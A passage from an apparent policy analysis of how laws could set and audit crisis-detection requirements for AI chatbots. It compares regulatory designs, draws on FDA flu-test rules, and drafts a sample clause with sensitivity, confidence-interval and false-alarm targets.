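An operator could meet the requirement for alerts by sending almost none. The law could make the operator publish how many it sends, but a minimum number would push it to alert more parents needlessly. Some responses avoid this trade-off, such as the button mentioned in FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), which lets patients reach further support with a single tap. The patient decides when to press the button, so it doesn't depend on accurate detection, but it can't help someone who doesn't ask.

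### Figures that expire

Legislators could leave the figures to a regulator and give each one an expiry date. The flu rule shows why the date matters. An FDA advisory panel discussed the new requirements in June 2013, the agency proposed them in May 2014 and finalised them in January 2017, and manufacturers of existing tests had until January 2018 to comply. The process took about four and a half years, during which a chatbot company could replace its model several times, and the resulting figures have no expiry date.

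The FDA has faster procedures that a chatbot regulator could copy. In a public health emergency involving a new flu strain, manufacturers have 60 days to publish test results after the agency tells them samples are available. The FDA also lets makers of AI devices submit a plan for future updates. An operator could similarly agree beforehand which changes to its model require a new test.

The law must also say what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. If the old target continues, the expiry date has no effect. If the target lapses, operators that dislike it have a reason to delay its renewal. A compromise is to let the target lapse but keep the duty to measure and publish, so that the regulator still has data for choosing the next target.

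The regulator should also require a confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that are plausible given the test results. Under the flu rule, if a rapid test catches 80% of infections in a study, the study must also show that the test's true rate is probably at least 70%, which takes just over 80 infected samples.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Can a regulator verify compliance? | How could an operator game it? | Who bears the false alarms? | Can small operators meet it? |
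|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published error rates | Yes, if an auditor can recheck the sample | Define crises narrowly or test easy cases | Users, in numbers the operator chooses but must disclose | Yes, if the regulator supplies the test and accepts small samples |
| Pass mark on a hidden test | Yes, for the test cases only | Recognise the test or learn its contents | Users, up to the ceiling | Yes, if the test is free |
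| Safe harbour | Only as well as the verifier can | Choose a lenient verifier or aim only for the figure | Users, with no limit unless the figure includes a ceiling | Often not, so they stay exposed to lawsuits |
| Separate figures for each response | Yes for hotline messages, less easily for alerts | Avoid the strictly regulated responses | Many users see needless messages, but few have a contact alerted | Yes for messages, but human review is expensive |
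| Figures that expire | Yes, with enough real crises to test | Delay the next figure or hold back improvements | Users, up to a ceiling the regulator must revisit | Only with shared tests or a longer deadline |

Commenters on the flu rule asked whether manufacturers of every size would have equal access to virus samples. The FDA replied that the CDC would make the same samples available to all manufacturers at the same time, and that a company could hire an outside laboratory to test them. A chatbot regulator could share simulated conversations in the same way, but it could not share one operator's private chats with another operator.

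Most of the designs can be combined. A single law could require every operator to publish its error rates, set a pass mark that expires for hotline messages, and leave alerts to stricter rules. A safe harbour is harder to add because it changes what injured people can win in court.

### Redrafting one clause

Suppose a bill says only that a chatbot must detect crises with "at least 95% sensitivity". The table shows what a drafter would need to add.

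| What to specify | Addition | What an operator could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Active or passive suicidal ideation, or self-injury, as judged by most of a panel of three clinicians | Count only explicit plans |
| Unit | One user's messages in one chat on one day | Count a months-long chat as a success because it once showed a hotline number |
| Component | The chatbot as the public uses it, which must show crisis resources | Count internal flags that never lead to help, or test a version that nobody uses |
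| Test data | A random sample that an independent auditor draws from complete records | Choose easy cases or treat test accounts differently |
| Confidence level | A 95% confidence interval whose lower limit is at least 90% | Pass by catching 19 of 20 crises, although the true rate could plausibly be 76% |
| False-alarm ceiling | Crisis resources in no more than 2% of other conversations | Show a hotline number to everyone |

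The full clause might read:

> A chatbot, as the public uses it, must show crisis resources in at least 95% of conversations in which the user expresses active or passive suicidal ideation or self-injury, and in no more than 2% of other conversations. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the first figure must be at least 90%. Each year an independent auditor must draw a random sample of conversations from the operator's complete records for the previous 12 months. Three independent clinicians must decide by majority which of them contain suicidal ideation or self-injury expressed by the user, using transcripts that omit any crisis resources the chatbot showed. A conversation means one user's messages in one chat on one day.

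The clinicians read transcripts edited to remove hotline numbers, because seeing one might influence their judgement. The clause counts a helpline shown to a novelist or a worried friend as a false alarm, but the 2% allowance should cover such cases.

If the sample contains 140 crises, the operator can miss up to seven. A chatbot with a true sensitivity of 97% would pass the sensitivity requirement about 94% of the time. One at 95% would pass 60% of the time, and one at 90% would pass 3% of the time. Operators would therefore aim somewhat above the stated figure.

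At a base rate of 1%, finding 140 crises requires reading about 14,000 conversations. If two clinicians spend five minutes on each and a third reads only those on which they disagree, the work takes a little over 2,300 hours, or more than a year for one full-time person. The auditor could reduce this by reading more of the flagged conversations and weighting the results, but the clause would need to allow it.

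A start-up might fail simply because it is small. With fewer than 35 crises in the sample, the lower limit falls below 90% even if the chatbot catches all of them. The law could let such companies take the regulator's hidden test instead.

The false-alarm ceiling also makes the target hard to meet, since the illustrative detector used earlier could catch only 83% of crises without exceeding it. Legislators can't know whether these figures are realistic until operators publish results from a common test, which is a good reason to require publication before setting a pass mark.

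### When the minimum becomes the maximum

Critics of safe harbours worry that a company will do only what earns the protection. A service with 1.2 million users in crisis a week, roughly the number for ChatGPT based on OpenAI's 2025 figures, would miss 60,000 of them at 95% sensitivity and 12,000 at 99%. If the law presumes that 95% is reasonable, an operator that could reach 99% has little legal reason to spend money on detecting the additional 48,000.

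The presumption would also weaken courts' useful power to find a whole industry negligent, as in the case of the tugboats without radios. If every company stops at 95%, each can point to the safe harbour and to its competitors. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, similarly warned at the FDA's meeting that companies might shield themselves behind the agency's authorisation of a device.

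Defenders can reply that many operators don't know how many crises they miss, and that those with poor detectors would have to improve them to gain the protection. The law could also set an expiry date for the figure and require operators to publish their results, so that customers could tell 95% from 99%. Ohio's bill would also require the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

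This reply works for a narrow presumption that ordinary evidence can rebut. A family could rebut it by showing that the operator knew its detector missed teenage slang and had an affordable fix, even though the detector scored 95% overall. The reply works much less well for Ohio's version, which demands stronger evidence and protects operators from claims of ordinary carelessness. California's compromise avoids most of the problem because a jury can consider a good audit but doesn't have to defer to it. But it gives companies less certainty, so fewer may volunteer for an audit.
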